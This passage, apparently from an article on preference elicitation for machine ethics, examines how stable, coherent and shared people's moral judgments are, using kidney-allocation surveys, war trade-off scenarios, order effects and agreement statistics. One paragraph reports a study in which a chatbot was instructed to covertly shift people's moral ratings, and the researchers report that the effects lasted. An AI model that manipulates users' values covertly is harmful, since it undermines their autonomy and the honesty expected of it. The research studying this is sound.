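In the easy pair, patient B has the advantage on every feature except life years gained. In the hard pair, each patient has the advantage on four features.

For respondent $i$ and scenario $S$, response stability is

$$RS(S;i) = \frac{\text{number of times } i \text{ chose their more frequent answer to } S}{\text{number of times } i \text{ saw } S}$$

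This formula and its stated range of 0.5 to 1 show that Keswani and colleagues calculated the share of answers that matched a respondent's usual one, although the paper's sentence introducing the formula describes the share that departed from it. On average, respondents departed from their usual answer between 6% and 20% of the time, depending on the scenario, and least often on the easy pairs.

These percentages understate how often people change their answers. Someone who gives their less common answer 20% of the time will give different answers on 2 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 32% of pairs of occasions. The 14% who changed sides on the sacrificial dilemmas also measures disagreement between two occasions, so it should be compared with the 32%, not the 20%.

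A person who answered by tossing a coin would have an average stability score of 66% over the six showings in three sessions, not 50%, because whichever answer came up more often would count as their usual one. A scenario with an average stability of 80% is therefore closer to coin-tossing than to perfect stability.

### Hard choices and unstable answers

Keswani and colleagues measured how difficult each pair was for each respondent. They estimated the respondent's weights from the scenarios that were not repeated, and used them to score the two patients:

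$$\text{difficulty}(A,B;i) = -\left|\sum_F w_F^{(i)}(A_F - B_F)\right|$$

Here $w_F^{(i)}$ is the weight that respondent $i$ puts on feature $F$. A difficulty of 0 means the two patients tie, and more negative values mean easier choices. Response stability was 4.3 percentage points lower for each extra unit of difficulty, so a tie is about 13 points less stable than a pair in which one patient leads by 3. People whose choices depended on many features also gave less stable answers, as did people who took longer to answer, though to a smaller extent.

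Keswani and colleagues conclude that the instability is more than random noise, because it depends on how people make the decision. That is right if noise means slips that are equally likely on every question. But the ordinary logistic formula predicts more wavering on hard pairs even if the weights representing a person's values never change, because a smaller lead for one option brings the choice closer to a coin toss. In *When Human Preferences Flip*, Xu, Ye and colleagues (2026) apply a similar idea to training language models, with the probability that an annotator's recorded preference is reversed depending on the case.

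The difficulty measure can make erratic respondents seem to face harder choices than other people, because erratic answers produce small fitted weights, and small weights make every pair look like a close call. The comparison between the six repeated pairs avoids this problem because the same people answered all six. Their answers were still less stable on the pairs with more conflicting features.

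Both kidney teams also found that people changed their own answers on the same scenarios where they disagreed with each other. Some of that disagreement may come from this inconsistency rather than a real difference in values.

### Whether the weights themselves change

Response stability covers only the repeated pairs. To find out whether respondents were changing their general way of deciding, Keswani and colleagues fitted a separate logistic model to each person's 60 answers from each session. They then had two sessions' models choose between the patients in 10,000 random pairs and counted how often the choices matched. *Model stability* between sessions $j_1$ and $j_2$ is

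$$MS(j_1,j_2;i) = \mathbb{E}_T\left[\frac{p^{obs}-p^{exp}}{1-p^{exp}}\right]$$

where $p^{obs}$ is the share of pairs on which the two models make the same choice, and $p^{exp}$ is the share on which they would match by chance, given how often each picks the first patient. $\mathbb{E}_T$ means the average over random sets of pairs. (The full formula has an extra term that sets the value to 1 when both models always pick the same side, which would otherwise mean dividing zero by zero.) If the models match on 85% of pairs and would match on 50% by chance, model stability is 0.35/0.50 = 0.70. A value of 1 means that they always match, and 0 means that they match no more often than chance.

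A value below 1 does not prove that the person changed, because two models of an unchanging respondent would still differ somewhat. Sixty answers are not many for estimating eight weights, and the sessions used random patients except in the repeated pairs. Models from sessions further apart matched less well, which is better evidence of gradual change, but the correlation was only −0.12.

### Four groups of respondents

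Keswani and colleagues split the respondents at the median on each measure, which gave four groups. "Unstable" therefore means less stable than the median respondent, so about half of any sample would count as unstable, however steady its members were.

| Group | People | Features their choices depended on | Change over the sessions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable answers, stable model | 147 | Few | Fewer still, with more weight on the most important one |
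| Stable answers, unstable model | 49 | Few, but more than the group above at the start | Fewer, with more weight on the most important one |
| Unstable answers, stable model | 55 | Many | Little change |
| Unstable answers, unstable model | 153 | The most | Still many, with shifting weights |

Most people fall in the first or last group because the two measures have a correlation of 0.65. Some of that correlation comes from the method itself, since erratic answers also make the fitted models erratic.

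The third column is based on *entropy*. Keswani and colleagues calculated the share $q_k$ of a model's decisions that each feature accounted for, then computed $-\sum_k q_k \ln q_k$. Entropy is 0 if a person uses only one feature and about 2.08 if all eight count equally. It fell from session to session in both groups with stable answers and stayed high in the other two.

They propose a different mechanism for each pattern. People with stable answers come to rely more on the feature they care about most. Those with unstable answers but stable models weigh many things in much the same way each time, which leaves many close calls. In the least stable group, the weights themselves change. The evidence for this last mechanism includes a correlation of 0.74 between the number of sessions and the total change in a person's weights. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the total is a sum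 of squared changes and so can never fall. The least stable group also answered faster than the people with unstable answers and stable models, which suggests that some of them were not thinking very hard.

Each mechanism has two possible explanations. People who simplify their rule might be tired, since a typical session involves 60 comparisons and takes 22 minutes, in which case a model should follow their earlier answers. Or they might be working out what they think by making choices, in which case it should follow the later ones. People who keep weighing many features might not have settled views yet, in which case the analyst should keep asking. Or they might believe that every patient deserves a fresh judgment. The recorded choices would look the same either way, so Keswani and colleagues recommend collecting people's reasons as well.

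Respondents who completed all five sessions rated how much each feature had influenced them. These ratings differed most from the fitted models in the two groups with stable answers, who rated more features as important than their choices depended on. The difference between groups was borderline (p = 0.05) and did not appear when respondents ranked the features or described their strategy in words. If it is real, some of the respondents with the most stable answers were using a shortcut that leaves out things they believe matter. Stable answers would then be easier to predict but no better as a guide to a person's values.

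### Effects on prediction

People whose answers are less stable are harder to predict. Keswani and colleagues trained a small neural network for each person on 80% of their answers and tested it on the rest. Like the logistic model, the network scores each patient and picks the one with the higher score. On average, it made 16 more wrong predictions per 100 for the least stable group than for the most stable one. Another kind of network, also trained separately for each person, gave similar results.

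They also fine-tuned the language model GPT-2 on half of everyone's answers to make one pooled model. For this model, the gap between the same two groups was only 0.05. But it made more errors than the individual models in every group, so the smaller gap is not an advantage. It also did slightly worse on the most stable people than on the two mixed groups, by 0.03. A person who follows one rule consistently is easy to predict from their own answers, but much of that predictability is lost when a model is trained to fit everybody.

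Some of the extra error is unavoidable. If a respondent gives their less common answer to a question a fifth of the time, a model that always predicted their usual answer would still be wrong a fifth of the time. If a model is meant to act on people's values, testing whether it picks a person's usual answer would be fairer than testing whether it matches what they said on one occasion.

Keswani and colleagues trained models on people's answers from a single session and tested them on later ones. In the least stable group, the error rate rose with the number of questions since training for models trained on the first, third or fourth session, and the result for the second narrowly missed significance (p = 0.06). The rise was small, at most about 1.5 percentage points for each doubling of the number of questions. Noise of a constant size cannot explain it, but a gradual change in values could,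 as could people answering less carefully as the sessions went on.

### Volunteers, imaginary patients and short intervals

All these figures come from people who returned for repeat sessions. Of the 1,410 who took part in the 2025 study, 1,227 passed the attention checks, 404 had at least three valid sessions, and 132 had five. The results leave out 71% of those who started. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong began with 461 people and had 241 by the third round. People who return and pay attention are probably more careful than average. If so, answers to a one-off survey of the general public would be less consistent than these studies report. Anyone who recognized a scenario and repeated their old answer would also make answers look more consistent than they are.

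The cases in these studies were hypothetical. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong consider the possibility that people don't take imaginary cases seriously enough and judge real ones more consistently. Neither their respondents nor those in the 2025 kidney study were experts, which matters for the Andersons' proposal to learn only from ethicists. Experiments have found that some morally irrelevant influences affect philosophers' judgments as well as other people's, but Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong leave open whether experts' judgments change as much over time.

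The intervals were also short. Respondents who completed all five sessions of the 2025 study took a little over eight days on average, while a hospital might use a model for years. *Was Aristotle right about moral decision-making?* reports correlations from 0.37 to 0.70 for people in Britain retested after two months on ten components of practical wisdom, such as moral deliberation. These correlations compare questionnaire scores, so they don't show how many people would reverse a decision about a patient.

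Over longer periods, other people's influence matters more. In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026), researchers had people rate an immoral event from 1 to 9 and then discuss it with a chatbot. They instructed the chatbot to raise low ratings and lower high ones within five minutes, without revealing the direction. The researchers report that the effects lasted. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong took a lasting change as a sign that someone had changed their mind for a reason. If a few minutes of hidden persuasion can also cause lasting change, an analyst cannot assume that a person's latest stable answer is the considered one.

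### Stable answers without settled views

*RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) argues that people often form a judgment on the spot from whatever the question makes salient, and that researchers then mistake it for a value the person already held. The kidney results are compatible with this. When one patient is better on almost everything, people judging from scratch will give the same answer each time, so steady answers to the easy pairs do not prove that anyone had a view beforehand. When the features conflict, changing their order may be enough to change the answer. But a person can hold firm values and still have no firm view about a particular pair, because those values favor different patients.

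One remedy is to keep only strong preferences. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people compared the same pairs of chatbot replies twice, three days apart, and preferred the same reply in 68% of 75 comparisons. Slight preferences were less consistent, so the researchers tested their models only on strong ones. That works for measuring how well a model predicts clear preferences. In kidney allocation, however, it would remove most of the hard pairs, which are the ones a hospital would most want guidance on.

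## Whether one person's answers to different scenarios fit together

A respondent can answer each scenario the same way every time and still contradict herself across scenarios, as Ines did when her choices among three kidney patients formed a circle. Such a circle breaks *transitivity*, the rule that someone who finds x at least as good as y, and y at least as good as z, must also find x at least as good as z.

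### Testing choices from different menus

Circular preferences are easy to spot when a survey reuses the same few patients. Most surveys don't, so a respondent rarely chooses between the same options twice. Economists have the same problem with shoppers, who face new prices every week, and they test for consistency using the *generalized axiom of revealed preference* (GARP).

A person who picks x when y was on offer shows that she finds x at least as good as y. If y is plainly better than z, she must find x better than z too, even if z was not on offer. She violates the Generalized Axiom of Revealed Preference (GARP) if her choices imply, directly or by transitivity, that she finds x at least as good as y and also that she finds y better than x.

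Guzmán, Barbato and colleagues (2022), in *A moral trade-off system produces intuitive judgments that are rational and coherent*, applied this test to moral judgments. They described a war between two foreign countries that country A is certain to win. Country A can bomb the enemy's cities, which kills civilians but ends the war quickly, or fight on with conventional weapons, which kills only soldiers. It can also combine the two. Respondents chose the combination of deaths that felt morally right. Across 21 scenarios, the number of soldiers at risk ranged from 2 to 7 million, and the number of soldiers saved for each civilian killed ranged from 1.17 to 7.

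Two of the scenarios that Guzmán and colleagues published are enough for a violation. In the table, (1, 2) means that, of the people who might have died, 1 million civilians and 2 million soldiers survive.

| | Civilians at risk | Soldiers at risk | Options |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scenario 6 | 3 million | 4 million | (3, 0), (2, 1), (1, 2), (0, 4) |
| Scenario 17 | 2 million | 7 million | (2, 0), (1, 3), (0, 7) |

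Suppose Tomas, another invented respondent, picks (1, 2) in scenario 6 and (2, 0) in scenario 17. In scenario 6 he could have chosen (2, 1), so he finds (1, 2) at least as right as (2, 1). But (2, 1) is better than (2, 0), because it saves as many civilians and a million more soldiers, so he must find (1, 2) better than (2, 0). In scenario 17 he turned down (1, 3), which is better than (1, 2), so he must also find (2, 0) better than (1, 2). His answers contradict each other, even though neither scenario offered both (1, 2) and (2, 0).

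Tomas accepted the deaths of 2 million civilians to save 2 million soldiers, but then refused to sacrifice 1 million civilians to save 3 million soldiers. Counting deaths instead of survivors also leads to a contradiction.

The argument assumes that saving more people is better, other things being equal, which few people would dispute here. An analyst studying choices between kidney patients could not make the same kind of assumption about a feature such as waiting time, because some respondents may count it in a patient's favor and others may count it against the patient.

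### How consistent people were

Guzmán and colleagues analyzed the answers of 1,745 American adults, whom they recruited online in 2016. Each person judged all 21 scenarios in two versions. In the baseline version, the civilians had opposed the war and the army had drafted the soldiers by force. In the other version, either the civilians had supported the war or the soldiers had volunteered. A person could violate GARP up to 152 times in each version. The table gives the baseline results and those of simulated respondents.

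| | No violations | Seven or fewer | Median violations |
|---|---|---|---|
| All respondents | 71% | 94% | 0 |
| Respondents who chose compromises | 59% | 92% | 0 |
| Simulated: random answers | about 0% | 1% | 61 |
| Simulated: each answer copied from a randomly chosen respondent | about 0% | 5% | 45 |
| Simulated: consistent except for one random slip | 39% | 76% | 1 |

In the two altered versions, 77% and 78% of respondents had no violations.

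The last row shows that one slip is enough to make 61% of otherwise consistent people violate GARP, so many of the real respondents with a few violations may have misclicked. The other 39% slipped without violating GARP, so having no violations does not prove that someone answered every question carefully.

The test is also easy for some people to pass, since a respondent who spares every civilian in all 21 scenarios cannot violate GARP. The better evidence comes from people who chose compromises, which save some soldiers at the cost of some civilians. Most dilemmas in moral psychology offer only two extremes, so they don't allow compromise. In this study, 71% of respondents compromised in at least one of their two versions, and they did so 58% of the time when they had the option. They were nearly as consistent as everyone else, even though compromising creates many more ways to be inconsistent.

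These results are encouraging for fitting a model to one person's answers. But the scenarios varied only two quantities, and respondents judged them all in a session of about 15 minutes. People may find it harder to stay consistent when comparing kidney patients who differ in eight ways.

### Greene's objection

Guzmán and colleagues think people are consistent because the mind unconsciously builds a "rightness function", which ranks all the outcomes a person can conceive of, and then selects the best one available. They present their results as evidence against the psychologist Joshua Greene's *dual-process theory*, in which an emotional alarm leads people to reject harming an innocent person, while slower reasoning leads them to save the most lives. Greene and Fiery Cushman had suggested that the alarm is absolute, so people cannot weigh it against anything else. If that were true, people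 would switch between harming no innocent person and saving the most lives, and would never feel that an option in between was right.

Greene responded in a 2023 letter, *The dual-process theory of moral judgment does not deny ...*, that the theory also allows judgments to respond to the numbers at stake. He cited earlier work on how people combine emotional reactions with an assessment of the outcomes.

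In *Reply to Greene*, Cosmides, Barbato and colleagues (2023) answered that he had missed their main point. They had found compromises that were consistent with one another, which responding to the numbers does not guarantee. The simulated respondents with copied answers responded to the numbers, on average, exactly as the real group did, but still had a median of 45 violations. They added that the work Greene cited tested only all-or-nothing actions, so it cannot be used to predict how many civilians a person would sacrifice.

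The reply is persuasive on that point, but Guzmán and colleagues' larger claim is too strong. They argue that no inflexible rule can produce consistent compromises, and that conscious reasoning can't either, because a person would have to keep track of up to 435 relations between outcomes. But a person could compromise consistently by following a very simple rule, which is to always take the middle option and, when two options are in the middle, take the one that saves more soldiers. In the published scenarios, this person would compromise in all 15 that allow it and never violate GARP. The rule always happens to select the option with the highest product of civilians spared and soldiers saved and, in a tie, the one that saves more soldiers.

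Respondents can't all have used this rule, because as a group they saved a larger share of the soldiers when each civilian death saved more soldiers. But the example shows that we can infer little about how a person reached her answers from the fact that she passed the test. That matters for the dispute with Greene, but less for machine ethics, where a model builder mainly needs a function that reproduces the answers.

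### Order and wording

In the war scenarios, the stakes changed from one question to the next. Other experiments keep the case the same and change something that should make no moral difference, such as the order of the questions.

Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2012), in *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?*, tested professional philosophers and two comparison groups, varying the order in which participants saw paired scenarios. Several scenarios concerned the *doctrine of double effect*, which holds, roughly, that it can be permissible to cause a death as a side effect of doing good but not as a means to it. The doctrine would explain why many people approve of diverting a runaway trolley but disapprove of pushing someone off a footbridge to stop it. Other scenarios concerned the difference between acting and failing to act, and whether luck should affect how much blame a person deserves.

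The order affected all three groups to a similar extent. It also substantially affected which general principles the philosophers endorsed afterwards. An analyst therefore can't avoid the problem by asking experts for their principles instead of their verdicts on cases.

Earlier experiments of this kind had mostly tested people without philosophical training. Some philosophers replied that the findings might not apply to trained experts, an argument known as the expertise defense, which Daily Nous' *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments* describes. The 2012 results weakened that defense but did not rule out that experts would do better with more time.

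Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2015) also tested this in *Philosophers' Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise, and Reflection*. According to *Professional Philosophers’ Susceptibility to Order Effects and Framing Effects* (2014), they recruited hundreds of academics with graduate degrees in philosophy and compared them with academics from other fields. Besides trolley problems, participants judged versions of Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman's puzzle about a disease that threatens 600 people. In one version, participants read that a program will save 200 of them, and in another that 400 will die. The outcome is the same, but people tend to prefer the program when they read about the lives saved.

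The philosophers were as susceptible to order and wording as the other academics. Making them wait and encouraging them to think about different versions of the scenario did not reduce the effects. The effects were also no smaller among people who said they already had a stable opinion or were experts on the issues.

This is a problem for the Andersons' GenEth program, because an ethicist who saw the same cases in another order might give different verdicts, and GenEth would learn a different principle. Surveys can shuffle the order for each respondent, as Guzmán and colleagues did, so that no single order biases the overall result. But shuffling doesn't reveal which answer a particular person would stand by, and with a single ethicist there is no group to balance the orders across.

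The philosopher Joanna Demaree-Cotton argued in 2016 that such effects are too small to make moral intuitions unreliable. In an invented example, 60% of people approve of an action when the scenarios come in one order and 45% approve when they come in the other. The order may have changed the answers of only 15% of people, while the other 85% would have given the same answer either way. The true share could be higher, since some people might have changed in each direction. An intuition that stays the same 85% of the time when the order changes is a fairly good guide to what that person thinks. The order matters more for a unified model that follows the majority, which would approve of the action after one survey and reject it after the other.

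### Text and virtual reality

Surveys also differ in how vividly they present a scenario. In *Virtual Morality* (Francis, Howard and colleagues, 2016), 20 people wearing headsets stood on a virtual footbridge with a large man in front of them while a trolley approached five people on the track below. A voice told them that they could save the five by pushing the man, and they had ten seconds to do it with a joystick. Fourteen of them pushed. Another 20 people read the dilemma as text. Four of them called pushing morally acceptable, and two said they would do it.

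The two groups consisted of different people doing different tasks, so the results don't show that half of the participants contradicted themselves. The readers only gave an opinion, while the people in virtual reality had to act, just after practicing pushing an object and hearing the voice say, "If you're going to push him, do it now". A person can believe that an act is wrong and still do it when five people are shouting for help, and Francis and colleagues themselves suggest that moral judgment and moral action may be separate.

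Later studies mostly found smaller differences. *Moral dilemmas in virtual reality* (Pucci and Gagliardi, 2025) reviewed 29 papers, including several on the footbridge dilemma.

| Study | Participants | Pushed in virtual reality | Endorsed pushing in text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Francis and colleagues, first study | 40 | 70% | 20% |
| Francis and colleagues, second study | 62 | 63% | 10% |
| Study of physical force | 40 | 54% | 41% |
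| Study of alcohol, placebo group | 48 in all groups | 75% | 25% |
| Study of people's justifications | 107 | 43% | 31% |
| Study comparing a push with a gesture (push condition) | 82 | 53% | 18% |

In every comparison, more people pushed in virtual reality than when reading, but the gap ranged from 12 to 53 percentage points. In the study of justifications, participants in virtual reality more often explained their choice by referring to other people, while readers more often referred to themselves. The two formats may therefore bring different reasons to mind.

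Driving dilemmas seem less sensitive to the format. In *How does the method change what we measure?*, Sütfeld, Ehinger and colleagues (2019) showed the same people both a realistic three-dimensional street and a version that replaced the scenery with words and simple markers. In the first of two studies, 85 participants chose which of two potential victims a car should spare, 20 times in each format. About half wore a headset and had around four seconds to decide, while the rest used an ordinary screen and had no time limit. The second study, with 93 people, used only virtual reality.

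Across all conditions, participants saved children about 90% of the time and elderly people about 10% of the time. The format made little difference, and Sütfeld and colleagues conclude that text and virtual reality measure much the same thing. They note that people usually compare victims in driving dilemmas, whereas in the footbridge dilemma they must choose between following a rule against killing and saving more lives. This could explain why the format matters more in the footbridge dilemma.

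One exception was that participants in the second study valued elderly people more highly in the realistic street. This shift was 4.6 on the scale of the fitted logistic model, compared with 2.6 for the entire preference for women over men. It may not reflect a change in moral preference, since some participants said they took longer to tell elderly people from other adults in the realistic version. The comparison between headset and screen was also inconclusive for the effects of age, so those effects may differ between the two.

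Presentation can also affect the earlier step of choosing a model's features. Gros, Kester and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Attribute Elicitation for Automated Vehicles*, showed people traffic scenarios as either schematic drawings or 3D animations and asked which considerations should guide an automated car. People who saw the animations gave more importance to physical damage and to how vulnerable the victims seemed, and less to preserving the car. They also agreed more often that the list of considerations was complete. The animations differed from the drawings in movement, color, depth and background detail, so it is unclear which of these mattered. Everyone judged what the car should do as an observer, which avoids the mix of opinion and action in the footbridge experiments.

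### One scoring function per person

Economists have proved that if a person's choices satisfy GARP, some scoring function fits all of them. The function can be very simple. Suppose Vera, also invented, values a civilian's life three times as much as a soldier's and adds up the values. She will sacrifice civilians only when each civilian death saves more than three soldiers. She spares all the civilians in scenario 6, where each death saves 1.33 soldiers, and saves all the soldiers in scenario 17, where each death saves 3.5. The same pair of weights explains both answers, even though she might appear to have switched principles.

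Her neighbor might value all lives equally and sacrifice the civilians both times. Like Ruth and Omar, she and her neighbor are both coherent, but no single function can reproduce the answers of both. Each simulated respondent with copied answers combined the answers of different people. Most of those people had no violations of their own, but the typical simulated respondent had 45. If a dataset does not record who gave each answer, the people in it could look confused even if every one of them was consistent.

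Guzmán and colleagues also fitted one function to the average answers of the whole group, which makes it a pooled model. With $c$ for civilians spared and $s$ for soldiers saved, it is close to

$$v(c,s) = \sqrt{\alpha c} + \sqrt{(1-\alpha)s}$$

where $\alpha$ is the weight on civilians. Because of the square roots, each further million saved on one side adds less than the one before, so the function favors compromises. But 367 respondents, about a fifth of the total, made the same extreme choice in every scenario of both versions. The group's function describes the average well and is wrong about all of them.

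### When context is a reason

The best-fitting $\alpha$ was 0.61 in the baseline version, 0.49 when the civilians had supported the war, and 0.80 when the soldiers had volunteered. If each civilian death saves three soldiers, these weights imply saving about two thirds, three quarters and two fifths of the soldiers, respectively. Answers to the same trade between lives therefore depended on who had consented to the war.

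The change in answers between versions looks more like a moral distinction than an inconsistency. Many people think that those who choose to take part in a war have less claim to protection from it than those who don't, and the answers moved in the direction this view predicts. Of the 1,378 people who could have moved in the opposite direction, 62% never did in any scenario. Most people who changed their answers between versions were also consistent within each version, and 86% of them had seven or fewer violations in both.

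A model that left out consent would treat these changes as noise. Adding consent as a separate term in a weighted sum would not help, because consent is the same for every option in a scenario. The model needs to weight the lives of civilians who supported the war differently from the lives of those who opposed it, and then one function can cover both versions.

The contrast between the two trolley cases is harder to classify. Someone who would divert the trolley but not push the man may be applying the doctrine of double effect. Dale and Gawronski report in *Brains, trains, and ethical claims* that Greene instead thinks people are reacting to the use of personal force, which he considers morally irrelevant. A model should keep the distinction on the first view and ignore it on the second. Here again, the choices alone can't show which explanation is right, so an analyst has to ask people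 for their reasons.

One way to do this is to ask the respondent, as GenEth asks an ethicist, whether the difference between the two cases matters. Many people would defend treating volunteers differently from conscripts, but hardly anyone would say that diverting the trolley was wrong because the question came second. However, the philosophers in the 2012 experiment endorsed different principles depending on which case they had read first, so an analyst also needs to vary the order of the cases when asking for reasons.

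## How agreement between people is measured

Ruth and Omar each give stable, coherent answers, but they choose different patients. How often a unified model would overrule its users depends on how common such disagreements are. Researchers measure agreement in several ways, and the same answers can look like near-perfect agreement on one measure and almost none on another.

### The majority share

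The *majority share* of a scenario is the percentage of respondents who gave the most common answer. With two options, it can't fall below 50%. The threshold for calling a result a consensus varies widely between studies. The Andersons' test of GenEth required agreement from three out of five ethicists, whereas Boerstler and colleagues required more than 90% agreement before they called a kidney scenario uncontroversial. In their second study, the three pairs of patients they had designed to divide people produced majorities of 53%, 63% and 72%, the last two of which would have met the Andersons' threshold.

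The share of people who choose the majority answer is higher than the rate at which two people agree. If a proportion $p$ of people choose one of two options, two people picked at random give the same answer with probability $p^2+(1-p)^2$. Two people therefore agree 82% of the time when the majority is 90%, and 62.5% of the time when it is 75%.

Small panels also exaggerate agreement on divisive questions. If a population splits evenly over a scenario, a random panel of five people will have a majority of at least 80% (4–1 or 5–0) in 37.5% of cases. A panel of ten reaches 80% in 11% of cases, and a panel of a hundred almost never does.

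### Cohen's kappa

Two people may agree often only because both nearly always give the same answer. Jacob Cohen's *kappa*, published in 1960, tries to correct for this. Suppose two people judge 100 cases as follows:

| | Second person: permissible | Second person: wrong |
|---|---|---|
| First person: permissible | 91 | 4 |
| First person: wrong | 4 | 1 |

They agree on 92 cases, so the observed agreement $P_o$ is 0.92. Each of them answers "permissible" 95 times and "wrong" 5 times. If they had handed out those answers at random, they would both have said "permissible" in 0.95 × 0.95 = 90.25% of cases and both "wrong" in 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.25%. The agreement expected by chance, $P_e$, is therefore 0.905. Kappa uses the formula behind the 2025 kidney study's measure of model stability to show how much of the remaining room for agreement the two people filled:

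$$\kappa = \frac{P_o-P_e}{1-P_e} = \frac{0.92-0.905}{1-0.905} \approx 0.16$$

As before, 1 is perfect agreement, 0 is chance level, and a negative value means less agreement than chance. Here the two people could exceed chance agreement by at most 9.5 percentage points, and they exceeded it by 1.5. If they had agreed that 46 cases were permissible and 46 were wrong, and had still disagreed on the other eight, four in each direction, chance agreement would be 50% and kappa would be 0.84.

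In *Challenges and Misinterpretations of Cohen's Kappa in Agreement Studies in Ophthalmology*, Kowalska, Holz and colleagues (2026) analyzed the verdicts of two examiners who judged from 60 dogs' left eyes whether the dogs should breed. The examiners agreed that 52 dogs should breed and one should not, which is 88% agreement but a kappa of only 0.18. When the researchers split the 53 agreed cases 27 to 26 between the two verdicts and kept the seven disagreements, agreement stayed at 88% but kappa rose to 0.77. On published scales, 0.18 counts as "slight" or "poor", but Kowalska and colleagues consider such cut-offs somewhat arbitrary.

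### Which figure a model builder needs

A program that called all 100 cases permissible would agree with each person on 95 of them, more than the 92 on which the two people agree with each other. So 92% agreement is no evidence that people share a way of recognizing wrong acts, or that a model could learn one from their answers. But on a similar mix of cases, a builder can expect any single verdict to contradict one of the two people about 8% of the time.

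A model that has to flag wrong acts needs people to agree on which acts those are. With $a$ cases that both people call permissible, $d$ that both call wrong, and $b$ and $c$ on which they split, the agreement on each answer is

$$P_{\text{permissible}}=\frac{2a}{2a+b+c}=\frac{182}{190}\approx 96\%, \qquad P_{\text{wrong}}=\frac{2d}{2d+b+c}=\frac{2}{10}=20\%$$

When one person calls an act wrong, the other agrees one time in five. The builder needs this figure, which kappa reflects only indirectly. It is based on only nine cases that either person called wrong, so the builder should also collect more of them. Doing so will tend to raise kappa even if both people judge exactly as before, so comparing kappas from datasets with different proportions of wrong acts is risky.

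Some statisticians regard a low kappa alongside high agreement as a defect, and they have proposed replacements. Shankar and Bangdiwala (2014), in *Observer agreement paradoxes in 2x2 tables*, compared several of them. Applied to the 100 moral cases, their formulas give these results:

| Measure | Correction for chance | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Cohen's kappa | Uses how often each person gave each answer | 0.16 |
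| Prevalence- and bias-adjusted kappa | Sets chance agreement at 50%, which gives $2P_o-1$ | 0.84 |
| Gwet's AC1 | Sets chance agreement low when one answer dominates, here 9.5% | 0.91 |
| Bangdiwala's B | Divides $a^2+d^2$ by the sum, over both answers, of the two people's totals multiplied together | 0.92 |

Shankar and Bangdiwala recommend B, which Bangdiwala devised, because it stays close to the observed agreement in tables where one answer dominates. *High Agreement and High Prevalence* prefers AC1 and warns that kappa tends to become misleading once one answer makes up more than 60% of cases. But staying close to the observed agreement can hide disagreement about the rarer answer. In one of Shankar and Bangdiwala's tables, two raters agree on 90 positive cases and disagree on the other ten, with each rater calling five of them negative. B is 0.90 and kappa is −0.05. If "negative" meant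 "morally wrong", the low kappa would usefully warn a builder that the raters never agreed that a case was wrong.

Another odd property of kappa does count against it. Two pairs of raters can each agree on 60% of cases but get different kappas because the raters in one pair differ more in how often they say yes. In Shankar and Bangdiwala's examples, raters who say yes 60 and 70 times in 100 get a kappa of 0.13, while raters who say yes 60 and 30 times get 0.26. The second pair would be expected to agree less often by chance, so the same 60% agreement produces a higher kappa. A strict judge and a lenient one could therefore score higher than two judges with similar standards.

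### Larger groups and rating scales

*Fleiss's kappa* extends the idea to any number of raters, who need not be the same people for every case. If $n$ raters judge case $i$ and $n_{ij}$ of them give answer $j$, the proportion of pairs of raters who agree is

$$P_i=\frac{\sum_j n_{ij}(n_{ij}-1)}{n(n-1)}$$

The analyst averages $P_i$ over all cases to get the observed agreement. Chance agreement is $\sum_j p_j^2$, where $p_j$ is the overall share of answer $j$. The last step is the same as in Cohen's formula.

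Suppose ten people judge each of ten scenarios and split 9–1 every time. On each scenario, 36 of the 45 pairs of people agree, or 80%. If the majority says "permissible" in five scenarios and "wrong" in the other five, chance agreement is 50% and Fleiss's kappa is 0.60. If the majority says "permissible" in all ten, chance agreement is 82% and kappa is −0.11, despite a 90% majority on every scenario. Fleiss's kappa is high when people draw the same distinctions between scenarios, so it can be low when nearly everyone approves of everything.

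*Measuring agreement among several raters*, which generalizes Fleiss's measure, notes that this problem affects all kappa-like statistics and recommends checking each answer's contribution separately.

*Krippendorff's alpha*, named after the communication scholar Klaus Krippendorff, starts from disagreement:

$$\alpha=1-\frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

$D_o$ is the observed disagreement between people who judged the same case, and $D_e$ is the disagreement expected if all the answers were shuffled among the cases. Alpha allows for missing answers, which is useful when respondents see different scenarios. It can also weight disagreements by how far apart the answers are. With squared distances on a seven-point scale of moral approval, the gap between 1 and 2 counts as 1 and the gap between 1 and 7 counts as 36. For yes-or-no answers, every disagreement counts the same, and the 100 cases above give an alpha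 of 0.16, almost exactly the same as Cohen's kappa.

Krippendorff advised researchers to rely on data with an alpha of at least 0.80 and to draw only tentative conclusions from values between 0.667 and 0.80. He meant this advice for content analysis, where trained coders apply the same written instructions to texts. Disagreement there usually means the instructions are unclear or someone misapplied them. Respondents to moral surveys get no instructions on what to value, so a low alpha may accurately reflect a divided population, and better data collection would not necessarily raise it.

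### Kendall's W for rankings

Some surveys ask people to put several options in order. *Kendall's W* measures how similar the orders are. If $m$ people rank $n$ options, $R_i$ is the sum of the ranks that option $i$ received, and $\bar R$ is the average of those sums, then

$$W=\frac{12\sum_i (R_i-\bar R)^2}{m^2(n^3-n)}$$

W is 1 if everyone ranks the options in the same order and 0 if all the options have the same rank sum. Suppose three people share Ruth's ranking of the kidney patients, K then L then M, and a fourth shares Omar's reverse ranking. The rank sums are 6, 8 and 10, so W is 12 × 8 / (16 × 24) = 0.25. If two people held each view, all three sums would be 8 and W would be 0, even though each person would agree completely with one other. W would also be close to 0 for a large group that ranked the patients at random.

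A high W can be just as misleading when only the top option matters. Suppose a population ranks ten patients and agrees on third place down to tenth, but half the people put patient A first and patient B second, and the other half reverse them. W is 0.994, but if there is only one kidney, the population is evenly split over who should get it.

### Testing for one shared answer key

*Cultural consensus analysis* tests whether a single set of correct answers could explain who agrees with whom. The anthropologists A. Kimball Romney and Susan Weller and the psychologist William Batchelder introduced it in *Culture as Consensus* (1986) to study shared knowledge in a community when the researcher doesn't know the right answers.

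In the version for yes-or-no questions, respondent $i$ knows the community's answer with probability $D_i$, called their *competence*, and otherwise guesses with a coin toss. The model also assumes that respondents answer independently and that the questions are equally difficult. Two people then match on a question if they both know the answer, and half the time otherwise. If $M_{ij}$ is the proportion of questions on which they match, it follows that

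$$2M_{ij}-1=D_iD_j$$

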